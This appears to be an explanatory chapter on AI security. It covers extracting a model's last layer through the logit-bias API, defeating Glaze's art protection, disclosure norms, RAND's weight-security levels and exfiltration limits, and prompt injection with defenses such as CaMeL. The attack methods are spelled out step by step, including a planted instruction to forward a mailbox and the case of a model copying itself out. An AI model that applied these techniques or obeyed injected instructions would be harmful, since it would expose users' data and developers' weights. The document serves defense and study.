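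OpenAI did not show customers the full list of scores. It gave them the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and also let them add a "logit bias" to the score of any token they chose. The attackers used the bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five. A log probability is the token's score minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that reply. If R is the token that was already the most likely, i is one of the promoted tokens and B is the bias, this common quantity cancels out:

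score of i − score of R = logprob of i − logprob of R − B

For example, suppose R scores 5 and i scores 1. With a bias of 10, i scores 11, and its log probability is 6 higher than R's. Subtracting the bias from 6 gives −4, the true difference between i's score and R's. The attacker can repeat this to recover the difference between R and every other token.

The attack was cheap on OpenAI's smaller models:

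| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance, confirmed that the widths were right, and asked the team not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models. The team did not copy the last layer of those models, and it deleted the data from the attack. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and one worked at OpenAI.

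Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could defend against the attack by removing the logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or adding false dimensions that make the model look wider than it is. OpenAI and Google both changed their services before the paper came out. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini explained that OpenAI had stopped customers from using the logit bias and log probabilities together. An attacker could still use the bias alone, raising and lowering it until the model's answer changed, but this takes many more queries.

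The paper estimates that the attack costs ten times as much with only one of the features as with both. With one, copying ada's last layer would still have cost only about $40, while copying the larger gpt-3.5 model's would have cost about $80,000. The fix therefore made the attack more expensive but not impossible, which seems reasonable given that the stolen layer had no known practical use.

Another team independently discovered the same flaw and published it a week later. This supports Carlini's view that keeping the attack secret after the fix would have achieved little, because the attack follows from simple facts about matrices.

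### How Glaze is meant to protect artists

Glaze is a free program designed to stop people from using artificial intelligence to copy an artist's style. A forger can download about 20 of an artist's pictures and use them to fine-tune (train further) an image generator. The fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on a home graphics card, and the generator can then produce pictures of anything in that style.

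Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a tool that alters each picture slightly before the artist posts it. Their group at the University of Chicago, which includes the computer scientist Ben Zhao, developed it with professional artists. The program first picks a style T that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and uses an image generator to redraw the picture x in that style. It then looks for a small change δ to the original picture that makes a model see it as similar to the redrawn one:

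choose δ to minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x redrawn in style T), while keeping the visible size of δ below p

Φ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of features. Because the original and the redrawn picture show the same things, most of the change is in features related to style. A generator trained on the altered pictures should learn a style closer to Van Gogh's than to the artist's.

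The change Glaze makes to a picture is an adversarial example made by the defender. The artist has to apply it before posting the picture, and the forger can then study the picture for as long as they like before deciding how to train on it.

Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 members of the artist community. Over 92% were willing to post pictures with changes of the size the team recommended. Artists rated the protection as successful in about 93% of cases, and in 87% when only a quarter of the pictures in the forger's collection were altered. The success rate stayed above 85% when the team tested countermeasures, including adding noise to the pictures, compressing them and enlarging the results with another model.

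The Glaze team wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the tool would keep working in the long run, and that they had repeatedly told users so. They hoped it would give artists some protection until laws caught up. Artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and VentureBeat reported over 2.3 million downloads by March 2024.

### The attack on Glaze

Soon after Glaze's release, Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reported a bypass that took less than an hour and said that the company had shared its findings with Glaze's developers. Spawning was promoting a different solution, its own service that lets artists opt out of AI training. Later in 2023, another group published IMPRESS, a method for removing protective changes from pictures. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, tested the group's code and found several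 limitations, including that it had little effect on pictures by artists whose work the generator had not already learned well.

Hönig, Rando and two colleagues, including Carlini, carried out a more thorough test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They attacked Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, assuming that every picture the forger could find had been altered.

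In their best method, noisy upscaling, the forger adds a little random noise to each picture and then enlarges it with a publicly available program. Its developers had trained the program on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and most of Glaze's change too. The Glaze team had tested almost the same attack with JPEG compression instead of noise, but that version failed because the enlarging program made the marks left by compression worse.

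To measure success, Hönig and colleagues compared forgeries based on protected pictures with forgeries based on unprotected ones. They used five historical and five contemporary artists, and generated pictures for ten prompts in each artist's style. Five people judged each pair, which gave 50 votes per artist for each question:

success rate = votes for the forgery from protected art ÷ 50

If the protection makes no difference, the votes should split about evenly, for a success rate of 50%. If it works perfectly, the rate should be close to 0%. The judges answered separate questions about style and quality, and the team averaged the results.

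Noisy upscaling scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. Even a forger who made no attempt to get around Glaze had a success rate of 30%. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the Glaze team's own results that this figure should have been at most 10%. They traced the difference to small changes in how they fine-tuned the generator, which artists can't control.

The paper gives good evidence that forgers can "easily" bypass every tool, but weaker evidence that the best forgeries are "indistinguishable" from those made with unprotected art. Judges preferred the forgeries from protected art at a rate of 42% or 43%, slightly less often than those from unprotected art. The rate rose above 50% when the team chose the best of four methods for each picture, but the forger with unprotected art had only one attempt. Protection also varied a good deal between artists,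 though it often looked strongest where the generator had trouble copying the style even from unprotected pictures.

The judges were paid online workers. Artists might have noticed more, but most of those Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that might show the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argued that ordinary people's opinions matter anyway, because ordinary people are the potential customers. The Glaze team, in its own surveys, asked artists whether the protection had succeeded, and counted a poor-quality forgery as a success for Glaze. These differences in questions and judges may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

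### Carlini and Zhao

In June 2024 somebody sent Carlini messages that Zhao had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao accused him of not caring whether his work improved security. Carlini replied publicly, admitting that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it but saying he also tries to limit the harm. He cited Glaze as a case where nobody can patch the flaw. Artists cannot take back the pictures they have already posted, and a forger can save them and wait for an attack.

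The two sides agree that the attackers gave notice. Carlini says his team sent Zhao's group a draft so that it could check for errors. The Glaze Project confirms on its website that both the IMPRESS researchers and Hönig and colleagues shared their findings, and acknowledges that the latter's 2024 attack had "significant results" on version 1.1 of Glaze. The developers used the findings to make version 2.1 more resistant. Hönig and colleagues had found that version 2.0, released after their user study, did not stop their attack, but they accepted that 2.1 protected against the specific methods they had described.

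The Glaze Project also replied that the attackers "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience" and how far artists will go to protect their work. Its developers said noisy upscaling works badly on some kinds of pictures. They also said version 2.1 did well in their own tests, though they could not be sure their copy of the attack matched the original. They described the changes in 2.1 as short-term and planned a stronger update.

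Carlini's comparison with a broken cipher is only partly right. He says the damage to artists who had used the first version was already done, but that is true only if forgers already knew how to remove the protection. Otherwise, publishing the attack made the old pictures less safe, and a delay would have protected them a little longer. Spawning had bypassed the protection early on, and noisy upscaling uses only existing tools, so at least some forgers could probably have worked out how to remove it.

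Waiting would also have had a cost. The download figures imply about 170,000 new downloads a month between June 2023 and March 2024. At that rate, a 90-day delay would have meant about half a million more downloads of a tool that its critics knew how to defeat. (The number of artists is probably smaller, because one person may download several versions.)

How much harm this would have done depends on what those artists would have done without Glaze. In the Glaze team's survey, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed some of it or expected to post less because of AI. An artist who starts posting again because of Glaze could be worse off if it fails. Those who would have posted anyway lose little except some picture quality, and may deter forgers who don't bother with extra steps. Zhao's group seems to have had artists who would post anyway in mind, while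 Hönig's was more worried about those who would post only because of Glaze.

On balance, publishing quickly looks right. Unlike the Berkeley students, artists could act on the warning, by posting less or in lower resolution. But Glaze was easier to patch than Carlini suggested, at least for new pictures. The developers had version 2.1 ready when they posted their reply, so a short notice period was useful even though it could not help with old pictures.

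Later work has supported the attackers' broader point. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which learns to recognise and remove the changes such tools make to pictures. It detected pictures altered by Nightshade, another program from Zhao's group, with 99.98% accuracy, and also worked on Glaze.

### Where to report a flaw

Carlini's team could ask OpenAI for permission before stealing part of its models, and had a co-author there. Most outside researchers have no such contacts. A company's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued if they run them anyway.

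In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbor would be a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosure. A technical safe harbor would be a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The second is harder because someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants to build one. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper way to appeal.

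Longpre and a larger group followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form that states, for example, which system is affected, how to reproduce the problem and which policy it violates. It also proposed that companies accept reports about a wider range of problems, and that a coordination center forward reports of flaws that might affect several companies. At present, someone who finds a prompt that works on five companies' models may have to find a contact at each company.

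Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have tended to cover the software around a model better than the model's behavior. OpenAI excluded prompts that get a model to say something harmful when it opened its program in April 2023, saying these were not separate bugs it could fix directly. Google's AI bounty program, launched in October 2025, also left out most problems with what a model says and asked users to report them through the product. Some companies have run separate bounties for jailbreaks.

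The lists security researchers use to track flaws have a similar limitation. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number and normally names the product and versions it affects. People can then check whether they have an affected version and install the fix.

The repetition flaw in ChatGPT shows why this is difficult for a model's behavior. The flaw appeared only some of the time, and how often depended heavily on which word was repeated. There was no faulty line of code to correct, because the memorized text was spread through the weights. It is also unclear which products an entry should have named. Nasr and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had memorized many of the same passages, and that one version of LLaMA also drifted away from the repeated word but did not produce training data. A company can also change a model on its servers without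 telling users, so a researcher who can't reproduce a flaw may not know whether the company has fixed it.

The model-stealing flaw would have been much easier to list, because it came from two features of a particular service, and anyone could check whether the service still let customers use them together.

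## Protecting model weights from theft

Carlini and his colleagues copied only one layer of a model by sending queries to OpenAI, but someone who breaks into a developer's computers could take all the weights at once. Security engineers have long guarded valuable files, and AI safety policy on theft has borrowed heavily from their work.

The main document is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND. Five of its six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, whose page about the report lists him as chief executive. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

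### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy comes without them. The copy keeps its refusal training, but a thief can usually remove that with a little more training. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or correct the stolen copy later. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

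The RAND team concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many people need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights, by contrast, take up terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read them.

### Attackers, from amateurs to states

The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. They include stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking in with guns. It also defines five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts then estimated how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with each vector.

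The table gives RAND's estimates for two attack vectors. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, but attackers can sometimes reach it, for example by infecting a USB drive that an employee later plugs in.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Finding and using a zero-day | Reaching an air-gapped network |
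|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | over 80% | 20–40% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | over 80% | 60–80% |

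(Insiders have far fewer resources than a crime syndicate, but they start with access.)

These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The estimates assume the target is an ordinary technology company with basic security, plus an air gap when the attack is on an air gap. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. For both reasons, the figures overstate the chance of a complete theft from a well-defended company.

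They also apply to a single operation, and RAND thinks the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If five agencies each made one independent attempt to cross an air gap, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

### What SL3 and SL5 require

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably withstand the attacker category with the same number, from OC1 to OC5. The RAND team usually placed a defense at the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack vector it guards against. Defenses against zero-days therefore start at SL2, and defenses against crossing an air gap start at SL3. Nine vectors in the table of estimates are out of reach for every attacker below OC4, although the text counts eight. One of them is getting a spy hired, which a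 company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore.

Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. These are some of the measures that RAND lists for two of them:

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | a few central locations, where staff cannot make extra copies | a completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that runs the model but cannot output its weights |
| People | at most 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 able to copy the weights | supervision for everyone who enters |
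| Suppliers | security as good as the company's own | in-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Testing | an elite outside team, which gets employee passwords | the company's own search for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defense | two | eight |

A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails. There are eight layers because a state may hold several zero-days at once. At SL5, every answer also takes the same time to produce, because differences in timing can leak information.

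RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over the details of SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about what SL4 and SL5 needed to contain.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Most of these measures would suit any valuable secret, but one depends on the enormous size of a model's weights. If a developer limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief inside the network may need years to get the file out:

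time to copy = size of what the thief needs ÷ permitted outbound rate

A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model in about 13 minutes. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data sent out across all connections to about 5% of the weights' size each year. For this model, the limit would be about 50 GB a year, so copying the whole file would take about 20 years.

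The thief may not need the whole file. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces 1,000 GB to 250 GB and still leaves a fairly good model. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which process each token, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. That quarter would be 62.5 GB and take 15 months to send. The RAND team therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, 5% of the useful part of a one-terabyte model would be 5 GB a year, rather than 50 GB.

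One of the report's examples shows how easily such limits can go wrong. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping the total below 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year, meets this target. But the report also suggests letting up to 50 researchers send out 1 GB a month each. A single researcher would need 83 years to send out the whole file, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB a year, or 60% of it, and would have a 4-bit copy in five months.

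An attacker who controls the software can remove any software limit on how fast data leaves, so SL4 requires hardware limits, such as cables that can only carry data slowly. A hardware limit slows the theft even if nobody notices it, and monitoring may catch the thief during the long transfer. The limit works less well for small models, which take less time to copy. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so a company still needs guards and searches.

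Some of the experts told the RAND team that this measure was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. They disagreed partly because the limit affects some uses much more than others. If a token takes up four bytes, a limit of 50 GB a year allows about 34 million tokens a day, or 68,000 replies of 500 tokens each. This is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The developer could run the chatbot from many sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but an attacker who got into several sites could collect a different part of the weights from each.

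### Security levels in developers' safety frameworks

By the time the report came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a voluntary framework that matched safety measures to what a model could do. The RAND team found that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. The policy paper *From Principles to Rules* (2024) soon cited the report when discussing weight security as something regulators might require.

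Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and kept its own security standards instead of adopting RAND's.

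Anthropic also has its own scale. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to secure sufficiently dangerous models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so "without significant expense". It first applied this standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with measures that included early limits on outbound data. But earlier that month it had revised the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's standard was weaker in that respect.

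Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A security target constrains a company less if the company can miss it and continue development. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has met its target, because publishing the details of a security system can help attackers.

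### The SL5 Standard

RAND generally advised companies to establish one security level before spending much on the next, but said that those that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on the slowest measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on those measures. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, put online in May 2026 and written by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

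The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the existing controls and adds instructions for a particular use, so companies that already follow the catalogue can see what is new. For example:

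| Existing control | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| Dual authorization | Two people approve any operation on the weights, and at least one holds the highest clearance. |
| Authorized software | Only tested and signed code runs where it can read the weights. |
| Unescorted access | Only staff with the highest clearance enter without an escort, and never alone. |
| Heterogeneity | Every link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. |
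| Prevent exfiltration | Hardware limits how fast data can leave. |

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training and anything else that reads the weights directly happen in an enclave, while experiments designed by the model run in the larger network. Each enclave occupies a single building, and when a transfer exceeds the outbound limit, staff must carry the data on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers.

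They start with buildings and hardware because companies cannot add these at short notice. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. The chips should be able to prevent even their host computer from reading the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

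The draft leaves open how large the outbound limit should be, whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether certification of a company's buildings by its own security chief means much.

Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to screen all incoming data for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks and adversarial examples, and to treat these as malicious code. But they concede, citing Biggio and Roli's history of adversarial machine learning, that the best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Their security standard therefore depends partly on detectors that neither field has managed to build.

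The draft classes a model that tries to copy itself outside the developer's systems as a kind of insider. It has no measures specifically for this, but a hardware limit on outbound data would slow the model as much as it would a human thief.

### Secrets small enough to remember

A thief who cannot get the weights may still learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels", matched to the same five attackers.

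Limits on outbound data do little to prevent the theft of techniques. A hundred lines of code might take up 5 kilobytes, which someone could send out in 45 seconds even under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Someone can also pass on an important idea in a short conversation or see it on a colleague's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that few people know a complete technique and only those who need access have it.

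The lower levels are mostly good business practice, and RAND's full report suggests that most leading developers might already be following them. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government support. The framework estimates what it would take to protect a given idea from a given attacker, but it does not determine which ideas deserve such protection.

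Protecting weights is of limited use against a state with enough chips and skilled staff, which might prefer to steal the training methods and train its own model. But the state would still have to pay for the training, and a less capable thief could not use the methods.

### Whether a model in daily use can be safe from a state

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because most state operations stay secret. The known cases are discouraging, since even American intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools.

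Model weights are much harder to protect than a backup in a vault, mainly because a model has to use its weights to answer a question. A developer can encrypt the stored file, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them.

The RAND team proposed running public-facing models inside sealed devices that would answer queries but never release the weights. Similar devices already protect the master keys that browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. However, those keys are tiny, while a large model needs many chips working together, so the comparison does not show that sealed devices will work for large models.

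Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by designing their network for internal use. They expect the most capable models to become more valuable for automating a company's own research than for serving customers. If they are right, the models that most need SL5 could stay behind an air gap. A company that also wanted to sell public access to such a model would still need something like the sealed devices.

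Nobody promises to make theft impossible. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. "Most" allows for some failures, so a single theft would not refute such a claim. The practical aim is to make stealing a model cost more than it is worth. A state with the chips and knowledge to train an equivalent model has no financial reason to steal one if theft costs more than training.

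Companies can easily overestimate how much it costs a state to steal model weights. Intelligence agencies keep collections of software flaws and use them repeatedly, so one more operation may cost them very little, even if it requires a Chrome browser flaw that a company might estimate costs $500,000 to find or buy. For this reason, RAND warns against judging security by the full price of an attack.

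### What it costs researchers

Security measures can slow research, and the experts disagreed about how much of a slowdown was justified. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The restrictions affect everyday work. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives the user full access to the weights, so it does not even meet SL3. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. Popular machine learning software would probably fail SL4's security review because it relies on so much third-party code. The SL5 draft forbids researchers from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave.

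RAND thinks better interfaces could remove much of the conflict. For example, a researcher could train a model further without seeing its weights by using two functions. One takes inputs and returns the model's outputs, and the other takes the gradients at the output end and returns those at the input end. Designing such an interface takes care, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time would reveal the whole model to someone who called it for every weight.

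A company that adopts SL4 alone may fall behind competitors that don't, and a thief can steal from a less secure company instead if its model is about as good. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that one developer's security is worth much less if the rest of the field does not follow.

### Whether open-weight releases make protection pointless

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND excludes these models from its security advice because guarding one copy is pointless when the weights are already public. It recommends that developers consider a model's risks before releasing it, since they cannot undo the release.

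It is harder to decide whether a company should still guard a secret model when another company may soon release an equally capable one. If open models catch up within a year, a limit that delays a thief by 20 years is little more useful than one that delays them by two. This is a good argument against spending heavily to protect older models.

The argument that theft matters little because open models soon catch up is weaker for the newest models. A year's delay gives software companies time to fix flaws that the model could help criminals exploit, and gives governments time to prepare for other misuse. It also denies a rival a year of using the stolen model for its own AI research. And open models may not catch up in every respect, because their developers can hold back a model that would be unusually helpful to someone building a weapon.

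## Prompt injection: filtering and training against system design

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights safe, the model still has to read text written by strangers. For example, an assistant that handles a user's email opens messages from anyone, and one of them may contain instructions meant for the assistant.

People began to notice this problem in 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate text that contained an instruction to do something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, even after Goodside warned it that the text might try to trick it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the problem its name. Companies were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending GPT-3 the result as a single piece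 of text. Within days, people had hijacked a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which at one point threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. (Preamble, an AI security company, later said it had found the weakness first and told OpenAI about it in May.)

In these early cases, the attacker was the person typing. At the AISec workshop in 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more dangerous form, indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants an instruction in an email or a web page, and the model reads it later while working for an unsuspecting user. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that this matters most for agents, because they can make payments and share documents, and the damage may be irreversible.

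### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database reads the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as code. The standard fix is a parameterized query, where the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command.

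Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately in the same way. He soon learned that one version of GPT-3 already did and was still vulnerable. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought a parameterized prompt was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing models.

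Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A developer can label part of the sequence as data, but the label is also just tokens. The model may have learned to treat the labeled part as data, but nothing guarantees that it will.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warned that comparing the two was misleading experienced web security staff, and thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever find a fix for prompt injection as complete as the one for SQL injection. He preferred to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers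 can repair an ordinary one, but he argued that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

He advised assuming that whoever writes the text also controls the model's tools. While a model is processing a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. He also feared a repeat of what happened with SQL, which developers built into much of the web before most had learned to protect it.

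### Training the model and filtering its input

One response is to make the model better at telling instructions from data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy (2024) ranks sources of text, with the developer's instructions first, the user's second and material from tools or web pages last. OpenAI trains the model on conflicts between these sources, teaching it to always follow the higher-ranked one.

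StruQ, from a team at Berkeley, puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved tokens marking the boundary. A filter deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The team trained the model on examples with a second instruction hidden in the data, always treating the answer to the first instruction as correct.

SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, shows the model two answers to each such example. One does what the user asked and the other does what the attacker asked. If p₀ is the model before this training and p is the model during it, the training increases

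log [p(user's answer) ÷ p₀(user's answer)] − log [p(attacker's answer) ÷ p₀(attacker's answer)]

This quantity grows as the model becomes more likely to give the user's answer and less likely to give the attacker's. The probability of the attacker's answer never reaches zero, and an attacker can search for wording that raises it again.

Both teams included David Wagner, one of the security researchers who re-tested image defenses in 2018. So security researchers also work on training-based defenses, and the disagreement is more about methods than about researchers' fields.

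Filters change the text a model reads without changing the model. A detector is usually a small classifier that inspects each email or web page and blocks anything that looks like an injection. A sanitizer such as DataFilter compares the untrusted text with the user's request, deletes instructions that don't belong and keeps the rest. A simpler method called spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so the model can identify its source. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

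Developers can add most of these defenses to an existing agent without redesigning it, and training seems to help against known attacks. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that further training of a small Llama model lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark's easiest tasks from 4.2% to zero, while the model completed slightly more of its users' tasks. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran a larger test, trying 949 combinations of task and attack on models with no added defense. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers cautioned that the GPT-5.5 result might reflect the test's fixed set of attacks, because adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model in an earlier study.

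Filters can also make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues found that two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the number of harmless tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text the agent needed. Willison objects, as security researchers usually do, to judging a filter by its average performance, and calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade".

### CaMeL: planning before reading

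The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to build the surrounding software so that this does little harm. In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. For example, the privileged model can have the software display the quarantined model's summary of an email without receiving the summary.

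Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make the model return an attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker.

Their remedy, published in March 2025, is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had both spent years breaking other people's defenses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose the email also contains a planted instruction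 to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger.

1. **The plan.** The privileged model writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address. It does this before anything opens the email, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The program has no step for forwarding the mailbox, and nothing in the email can add one.
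2. **The labels.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
3. **The quarantined model.** This model reads the email and may well be fooled. But it has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The worst it can do is return the wrong one. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
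4. **The policy check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the user's policy, which might allow email only to known contacts. If the address is Bob's usual one, the reminder goes out. If it is a stranger's, the interpreter asks the user first.

Even if the user approves the wrong address, the stranger receives a reminder about a meeting and not the mailbox.

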